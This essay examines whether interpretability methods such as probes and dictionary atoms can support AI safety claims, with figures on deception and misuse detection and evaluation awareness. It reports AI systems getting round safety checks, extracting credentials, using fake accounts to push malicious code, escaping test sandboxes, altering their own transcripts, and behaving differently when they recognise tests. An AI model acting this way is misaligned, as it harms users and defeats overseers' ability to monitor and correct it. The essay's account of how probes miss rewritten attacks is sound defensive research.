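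Yeo and colleagues report a more favourable result, in which refusal atoms helped a linear probe recognise unfamiliar jailbreaks. Their selection method may explain the difference. They started with atoms close to the model's refusal direction and kept those with the largest estimated effect on the model's output, rather than those most strongly associated with a label. Associations with a label are more likely than estimated effects to be accidents of the training data.

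### Probes for lies and deception

Detecting deception is harder than detecting harmful requests. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on the two datasets involving deception about insider trading, and 0.606 on the third, which involved sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

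The activations contained the necessary information, since probes trained directly on the new datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95. To see whether the role-play data could have produced a better probe, Yoo and Skapars restricted training to a few principal components of the role-play activations. They chose the components with the help of labels from the new datasets but still fitted the probe's weights to the role-play data:

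| Components available to the probe | Insider trading (harder dataset) | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen with labels from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Chosen by a language model from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |

So a probe existed that worked on both distributions, but ordinary training didn't find it. In the bound, λ was probably moderate, and the problem was that the role-play data weren't enough to distinguish this probe from worse ones. The method in the last row used no labels from the new datasets. Instead, a language model read examples for each component and judged whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. This is close to the test Marks proposed, but uses principal components instead of atoms. It worked well on one dataset and poorly on the other.

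Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined what earlier lie detectors respond to. They instructed models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and compared each character's false answers with the true answers the model gives as an ordinary assistant. A probe could do well on this test just by recognising the instruction to play a character, so in a second test they placed both answers after the same instruction.

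A third test separated truth from obedience. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets, as (13), and the wrong one in the required form, as [11]. The table gives the AUROC for truth in Llama 3.3 70B for several probes, identified by their training data:

| Training data | Separate instructions | Same instruction | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
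| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Paired truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements, plus questions requiring a wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUROC near zero means that the probe almost always ranks false answers above true ones. For example, suppose the activation is tu + 2cv, where t is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, c is 1 for obeying and −1 for disobeying, and u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. If t and c always agree in the training data, the difference between the class averages points along u + 2v. A probe in that direction gives a score of t + 4c, which is 5 for true answers and −5 for false ones, so the probe looks perfect. In the bracket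 test c = −t, so the score becomes −3t and every false answer ranks above every true one.

Von Klinski and colleagues built the probe in the last row of the table. Its training data included questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, which separated truth from obedience and from the model's most likely answer, so its perfect score on the bracket test is unsurprising. Its 0.976 on role-play is better evidence, because the training data contained no role-play characters. The probe also stayed above 0.9 in both role-play tests on two Gemma models.

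These repairs may not fix every confusion. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on the bracket test and on two similar tests, but scored only 0.171 on role-play with the same instruction. Something other than the three tested factors must have caused the low score. The researchers expect their own probe to have undiscovered weaknesses of this kind too.

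Training a probe on more kinds of deception helps, but studies differ on how widely a single probe generalizes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes for five kinds of truth transferred well to one another in Llama 3.3 70B, but failed on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and on lies in a setting that reversed the usual expectation of honesty. A probe trained on that reversed setting scored about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth. A probe trained on all the domains together scored high on each of them. This shows that a common direction exists, but it doesn't test whether the probe would work on a new domain, because its training data included every domain tested.

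Probes transferred much better between sycophancy and the other kinds of truth in base models than in chat models. Training a model as an assistant can therefore separate concepts that one probe previously covered, so a probe may need retesting after its model changes.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, are less optimistic about a universal detector. Their best single probe raised the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit, because they chose the probes after seeing the results. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and train a probe for each. This is sensible for known threats but provides little protection against kinds of deception that nobody has listed.

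### Monitoring misuse of Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed for a system in public use. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash directly, without a feature dictionary, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Running one costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to check the same prompt.

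Most of the training prompts were short, but users can submit up to about a million tokens. Suppose a probe scores each token of a 500-token attack at 4 and each token of ordinary code at −1. The attack alone averages 4. In a 900,000-token prompt that is otherwise ordinary code, the average is about −1, so a probe that averages over tokens will miss the attack.

Using the highest token score instead finds the attack but causes false alarms. If one ordinary token in a million exceeds the threshold by chance, a 1,000-token prompt triggers an alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a design that computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and takes the highest.

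They tested 16 classifiers, including Gemini models with instructions to look for attacks. The long prompts were synthetic combinations of real coding requests or attacks with large amounts of code. In the last column, Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten each attack as part of a story:

| Classifier | False alarms, long prompts | Missed: long prompts | Missed: several turns | Missed: known jailbreaks | Missed: rewritten attacks |
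|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Attention probe, highest token scores | 44.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

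An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. Adding long prompts to its training data almost eliminated the misses on long attacks but made training 22 times as expensive. The ten-token windows eliminated most of the same misses without any long training prompts. Both solutions worked because the researchers knew what the shift would be.

Variety in the training data helped less with attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The selected probe missed about a quarter of these attacks in the test, even though the training data included attacks of this kind. The probe that used the highest token scores caught nearly all of them, but it also raised false alarms on 44% of long ordinary prompts, which would make it unusable.

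False alarms matter a lot because attacks are rare. The selected probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of short coding requests from real users and missed 8.6% of short attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a million prompts would produce about 91 correct alarms and 7,000 false ones. The researchers therefore weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks when choosing each probe's threshold. The ordinary training requests came from one Google service and the test requests from another, so the 0.7% already reflects a modest shift in the data.

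A language model can check the cases where the probe is uncertain. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. These findings informed the misuse probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

None of this solved the problem of attackers who adapt. The selected probe missed 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten only once, with no feedback about whether the probe had caught them. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, about 81% of attackers would get past the probe within three tries. But each failed attempt would also give the operator a chance to notice the user.

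## What a safety claim based on features has to assume

Suppose a company watches an atom for deception while it tests a model, and the atom is never active. The company may want to conclude that the model won't deceive its users. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The dictionary contains an atom for deception.
2. The atom is active whenever the model deceives someone.
3. The atom was inactive on all the test inputs.
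4. Deployment inputs are like the test inputs.

Even if all four assumptions hold, they only cover deception. A model can do serious harm without deceiving anyone, so a company that wants to call its model safe has to repeat the argument for every dangerous property, and it may not think of them all.

### Finding an atom for a dangerous property

Dangerous behaviour is rare in most text, and rare concepts often get no atom, as with refusal in the web-text dictionary for Qwen 1.5. A company can answer that it can search for the right atom. Anthropic did such a search for the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, generating pairs of texts that differed in a chosen concept and looking for the atoms that distinguished them. The concepts included deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

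Such a search always returns something, since some atom will separate the pairs best. With few pairs, it may do so by luck. If an unrelated atom is equally likely to be more active on either text of a pair, the chance that it is more active on the deceptive text in all of 16 pairs is 1 in 65,536. A dictionary of 65,536 unrelated atoms would contain one such atom on average. With 40 pairs, the chance that the dictionary contains any such atom falls below one in ten million. More pairs don't help, however, if the deceptive texts also share some other trait, like the question marks that helped separate harmless prompts from harmful ones in Google DeepMind's data.

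The network may also have no variable for the property, as in Smith's point about tacit goals. A model could mislead people because its training rewarded agreeable answers, without having any variable that distinguishes misleading answers from honest ones. The company can reasonably respond by narrowing its claim to deliberate deception, where the model represents the truth and writes something else. Deliberate deception may well be the more dangerous kind, but the narrower claim no longer covers everything that could mislead a user.

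### Cases the atom misses

Researchers can estimate how often the atom is active on deceptive replies only from replies they already know to be deceptive. If the atom is active on every one of 100 independent examples, it could still be inactive on about 3% of all deceptive replies.

The source of the examples is a bigger problem than their number. Nobody has a large collection of natural cases in which a model secretly worked against its developers, so researchers use role-play or train models to misbehave. The value of s on those examples may be weak evidence about real cases. Lie detectors trained on one kind of deception have worked poorly on other kinds.

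It also matters which property the atom tracks. In one Mythos Preview episode, an automated safety check stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model agreed that the check was right, then planned to leave a place in the script where the user could add the flag. Atoms for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote the plan, although the text mentioned none of them. Yet a second tool, which describes activations in words, suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the atoms tracked the act of getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. This reading is uncertain because the second tool can produce false details. If it is right, an auditor who used the atoms to detect knowing wrongdoing would have misread this episode.

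A safety claim also depends on the threshold for flagging a transcript. Anthropic's monitoring took each atom's highest coefficient in a transcript and flagged the transcript if that value was in the top 1% for a reference set. Each atom would flag about 1% of ordinary transcripts, and 100 independent atoms would together flag about 63%. Anthropic used Claude to group the flagged transcripts and discard uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was merely reading about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying groups. A high threshold is reasonable for finding cases worth reading, but an unflagged transcript may still contain plenty of weaker activity, so the lack of a flag doesn't show that the concept is absent.

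### What a million tests can show

The third premise is the easiest to check, and we can put a number on it. If the atom is active on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it stays inactive in all of n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A million tests without an activation give an upper bound of about 3 in a million on the activation rate. This is a strong result, but a service with ten million requests a day could still have about 30 activations a day.

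The tests have to be independent, but many test suites contain variations on the same scenario. If the million tests consist of 1,000 scenarios with 1,000 variants each, and the atom behaves the same way on every variant of a scenario, the company has effectively run 1,000 tests, and the bound is 3 in 1,000.

To carry the bound over to deployment, let P_S(x) and P_T(x) be the probabilities of input x in testing and in deployment, and let a(x) be 1 if the atom is active on x and 0 if not. If no input is more than r times as common in deployment as in testing, then

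Σ P_T(x) a(x) ≤ r Σ P_S(x) a(x) = rp.

With r = 100, the bound rises to 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 activations a day in the example. For kinds of input that the company never tested, P_S(x) is zero, so no value of r is large enough and the tests give no bound for those inputs. If such inputs make up 1% of deployment, the overall bound is about 1.03%. Running ten times as many tests on the kinds of input already covered would lower it only to 1.003%.

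This reasoning assumes that the inputs that became more common are exactly the ones that activate the atom. Attackers can make that happen, because they look for those inputs and can send one as often as they like once they find it. A rate measured on ordinary inputs is therefore very weak evidence of how often the atom will activate under attack. For ordinary changes, such as a new group of customers, the assumption may be too pessimistic, since it would hold only by an odd coincidence.

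The company's best reply is to draw its test inputs at random from real traffic, or to run the atom on all of it. The fourth premise then concerns only how much next month's traffic will differ from last month's. This is a large improvement, but it replaces a claim made before release with monitoring after release, which protects people only if someone can act before the harm is done.

These figures all describe how often the atom is active, not how often deception occurs. If deception occurs on a fraction q of inputs and the atom is active on a share s of those cases, then q is at most p/s. With s = 0.5, the original bound doubles to 6 in a million. If s is unknown, there is no bound on q, because an atom that is never active would also pass a million tests.

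A 2026 search by Anthropic shows how coverage and sensitivity both affect a finding of absence, though it used transcripts rather than activations. Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic wanted to know how often. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

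The second search is much better evidence, partly because it found four incidents the company already knew about. But a search that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four 5% of the time if they were independent. The known incidents also all came from tests built by one outside partner, so the search could be worse at finding incidents that look different.

### Tests that the model recognises

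A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. This breaks the fourth premise even if the test prompts look just like deployment prompts to the people who wrote them. Suppose a model deceives people only when it classifies the situation as real use, and it classifies 1% of a million tests that way. Only those 10,000 tests provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. The bound is then 3 in 10,000, and if the model detects every test, the tests provide no bound at all.

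Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, which reveals some of this awareness. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did not always put significant awareness of tests and grading into words. For a post on its alignment blog, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model doesn't mention a test, and acknowledged that this is far from enough. Internal evidence is therefore especially valuable, because it may reveal awareness that the text does not.

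Companies have begun to publish such measurements. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that internal readings suggested the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a figure of 43% for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, but on a different and stricter measure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 required a link between the model's awareness and a specific choice it made. Three earlier models scored between 32% and 36% on this measure.

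Correcting the sampling bound with the 43% means assuming that the model took the other 57% of tests for real use. Of a million tests, 570,000 would then count, and the bound would rise only from 3 to about 5 in a million. But a score below 6 doesn't show that the model was unaware, since a score of 2 to 5 can mean weak evidence of awareness, or awareness with no visible link to a choice. The assumption is also a claim of absence, and it depends on the same premises as the original argument. The unrecognised tests may also be less useful. In Mythos Preview's written remarks, clear recognition came mainly in the most extreme scenarios and in those that hinted at testing, and extreme scenarios are where we would most like to know what the model does when it thinks the situation is real.

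cheema raises a different objection, that the 43% doesn't tell us whether awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A model might word a refusal differently because it suspects a test, or it might hold back from sabotage. Both could count as a substantive choice, and only the second should greatly reduce our confidence in the results.

Researchers can study how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour by suppressing the directions that represent that awareness and repeating the tests. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some of the interventions made misaligned behaviour more frequent. With Mythos 5, Anthropic found that steering against awareness of being graded changed how the model communicated in coding tasks, and that this awareness was lower in deployment settings than in training. The lower awareness is direct evidence that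 the model's internal state differs between the two settings.

If suppressing awareness makes behaviour worse and steering with random directions doesn't, that is a reason for concern. If behaviour stays the same, awareness may not have mattered, or the intervention may have removed only part of it and left enough to sustain the behaviour.

After Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic both found it to be the most aggressive model in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. The two explanations imply different behaviour in deployment, and it is hard to tell from the models' test outputs which is right.

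Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. Reckless behaviour that a model shows only when it believes nothing is real can therefore still do damage, and a company can't dismiss it as an artefact of testing.

### Why it is easier to show that something is there

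"This atom affected this output" is a much more modest claim than "the model never does this", and most of the problems above don't touch it:

| Problem | Claim that a concept was present | Claim that a concept is absent |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary lacks other atoms | Little effect | May hide the concept |
| The atom misses some cases | Little effect | May hide the concept |
| The atom is active for other reasons | Can make the claim false | Causes false alarms |
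| Deployment differs from the tests | The case found still stands | Can make the claim false |

A presence claim requires one good case, in which the researcher shows that the atom was active, that changing it changes the output, and that other explanations for the change are unlikely. If the claim is still wrong, researchers lose some time following it up, and other evidence can reveal the error.

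Anthropic's 2025 audit of a model with a hidden objective is the best-known success. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes how researchers taught a model about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited others that its training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from the reward model. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed.

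A dictionary was useful in this audit even if it was incomplete and would have come out differently with a new seed, because it only had to suggest a lead that the teams could follow up in the training data and the model's behaviour. The experiment was also favourable because the model had learned about the flaws from texts that described them explicitly, so the concept was probably well represented and easy to name. An objective that arose by accident might be neither. The game used a model that did have a hidden objective, so we can't tell from it how often the same methods would cast suspicion on a model without one. The fourth team's failure is a warning too, because the team could have truthfully reported that it found no hidden objective, and readers would have been misled.

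The Mythos Preview system card contains presence claims about a model that nobody had deliberately corrupted. In one training episode, an atom labelled "strategic manipulation" became active while the model searched a file system for the criteria by which its work would be scored. In another episode, a user in a coding session asked the model to push a signed code change. The model lacked the credentials and tried to extract them from a running process's memory. An atom for "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points, most strongly when the model suggested the tools for reading that memory.

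Anthropic then steered an earlier version of the model with this atom on the same episode. Lowering the atom's activity made the model try ordinary methods and stop searching for credentials. Raising it moderately also reduced the searching, but mainly because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad behaviour more common and a larger one suppressed it. Anthropic suspects that the atom represents both the idea of the risky action and a negative judgement of it.

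These experiments show that the atom affects the behaviour. They also show that a high coefficient may precede either the dangerous act or a refusal, so one can infer little from the coefficient alone. The effects of individual atoms also often changed during the later stages of training, so a result for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

### How much weight internal evidence carries today

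None of Anthropic's overall safety arguments rests on the four premises alone. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview has two main parts, one on whether the model would attempt something harmful and one on whether the company would stop it. Internal evidence plays a small role in the first. The report judges it very unlikely that earlier models had dangerous goals but were careful enough never to reveal them. Its main reason is that those models seemed bad at hiding things, and it describes the "limited amount" of interpretability work on them as further reassurance.

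By August, Anthropic had divided the argument into eight numbered claims. One of them, in its *Risk Report* (2026), is that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The claim rests on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, knowledge of the actual training, and the alignment assessment, which includes the internal evidence. The report acknowledges that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because what the models had done in the cybersecurity incidents outweighed the reassurance from the other sources.

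Outsiders have had little chance to check the internal evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of the evaluation organisation METR, was based only on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers could therefore assess the report's claims about activations but could not examine the activations themselves. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

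One reason to treat internal evidence as one layer among several is that even a weak internal check can add a lot of protection if it fails in different cases from the other checks. Suppose each of three checks misses one dangerous model in ten. If the failures are independent, only one in a thousand gets past all three. If all three miss the same models, for example because those models recognise tests, one in ten still gets past.

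Such a check is increasingly needed because the usual layers of monitoring rely on what models write and do. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) describes a decline in several properties that this monitoring depends on. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), says that some of them are weakening faster than expected. AISI still thinks that no other method can yet fully replace readable reasoning.

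Henry (2026) argues in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows what is missing. AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their test environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. They found that the agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and had succeeded in small ways in about 7% of those evaluated. Yet the words "activation" and "interpretability" do not appear in METR's 91-page report. By then the main model was no longer available to query, so nobody could have examined it.

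It is less clear that examining the activations would have helped. As Henry acknowledges, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had written in 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting over long periods in complicated environments. The OpenAI incident involved this kind of behaviour.

That difficulty was one of the team's reasons for its pragmatic programme, in which researchers choose a task that bears on safety, measure progress on it, and use whatever method works. Under this approach, a direction that helps catch attacks is useful whether or not it is a true model feature. An advantage of the programme is that researchers can see when it fails. Google's misuse probes, which don't use a dictionary, are a good example of what it can produce. Joshi and colleagues don't reject the programme, but they argue that researchers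 also have to say when success on a measurable stand-in should carry over to the real problem. This is hardest for dangers that have never occurred, because any stand-in for them will differ from the real thing in unknown ways.

Ambitious interpretability aims for a complete account of how a model works. Barez and colleagues list it and the pragmatic programme among six research orientations, and warn about false confidence from partial understanding. Its supporters have a good argument for it. If we could account for everything a network does, failing to find a mechanism for deception would be strong evidence that there isn't one. With a partial account, the mechanism may be in the part we haven't explained. Weight decomposition is a step towards a complete account, but its results so far come from a small language model and are not yet robust.

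The three positions conflict less than the debate suggests. A company that has to decide about a release this month can use only the partial methods that exist, and it makes sense to judge those by how much they add to other checks. These methods can't support a claim that something is absent on their own, so a complete account is still worth working towards. Until there is one, a company shouldn't write a safety case that assumes it exists.

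### What a company should disclose

Joshi and colleagues recommend that a claim about a network's internals state exactly which quantity it estimates and which other explanations would fit the same evidence. For the deception atom, the quantity might be how often it exceeds a given threshold on real coding requests in one month. The rival explanations might include that the atom responds only to deception in English. A company could support the claim further with these disclosures and checks:

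- **The fitting data and the examples.** Readers need to know which texts the company used to fit the dictionary, choose the atom and name it, and whether the texts include the languages, formats and long agent sessions that the model meets in use. The company should also give the number and origin of the deceptive examples on which it estimated s, and how many the atom missed.
- **Reconstruction error on live traffic.** An average isn't enough. If the unexplained variance is 15% on most traffic but 90% on one input in a thousand, the average is 15.08%. The company should report the error separately for different languages and uses, along with the worst cases. It can compute these figures without publishing anyone's conversations.
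- **A refit on recent traffic.** Atoms in the new dictionary that have no partner in the old one may represent concepts that the first corpus missed. The company should report a refit on the old data as a baseline, and test whether the new atoms affect the model's behaviour.
- **Several seeds.** If an atom for deception appears in 60% of independent fits, a single dictionary has a 40% chance of lacking it, while the chance that five all lack it is about 1%. Monitoring with several dictionaries therefore helps with atoms that come and go. It doesn't help if the corpus contains no deception for any of them to learn from.
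- **The tests.** The number of independent scenarios matters more than the number of prompts. The company should also give the threshold, the share of tests that the model seemed to recognise, and the results when it suppressed that recognition.
- **The version of the model.** Each result should name the version on which the researchers obtained it, and the company should repeat the main interventions after further training.

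A company should also disclose whether it has trained the model against the atom. If training penalises a model whenever a deception atom is active, the model may become more honest or may learn to represent deception in a way the atom doesn't detect. In the second case, the atom would stay inactive while the model was being deceptive, which could be mistaken for honesty. Anthropic says that it sometimes fixed training problems revealed by its monitoring of Mythos Preview, but that it never used the atoms directly as a training signal.

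Outside researchers can't verify most of this from a published report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for evaluators who work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. One reason is that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. For claims about features, this access would have to include the weights, the activations and the data used to fit the dictionary. The company would also have to keep every model involved in a serious incident so that investigators can rerun the transcripts and see which atoms were active.
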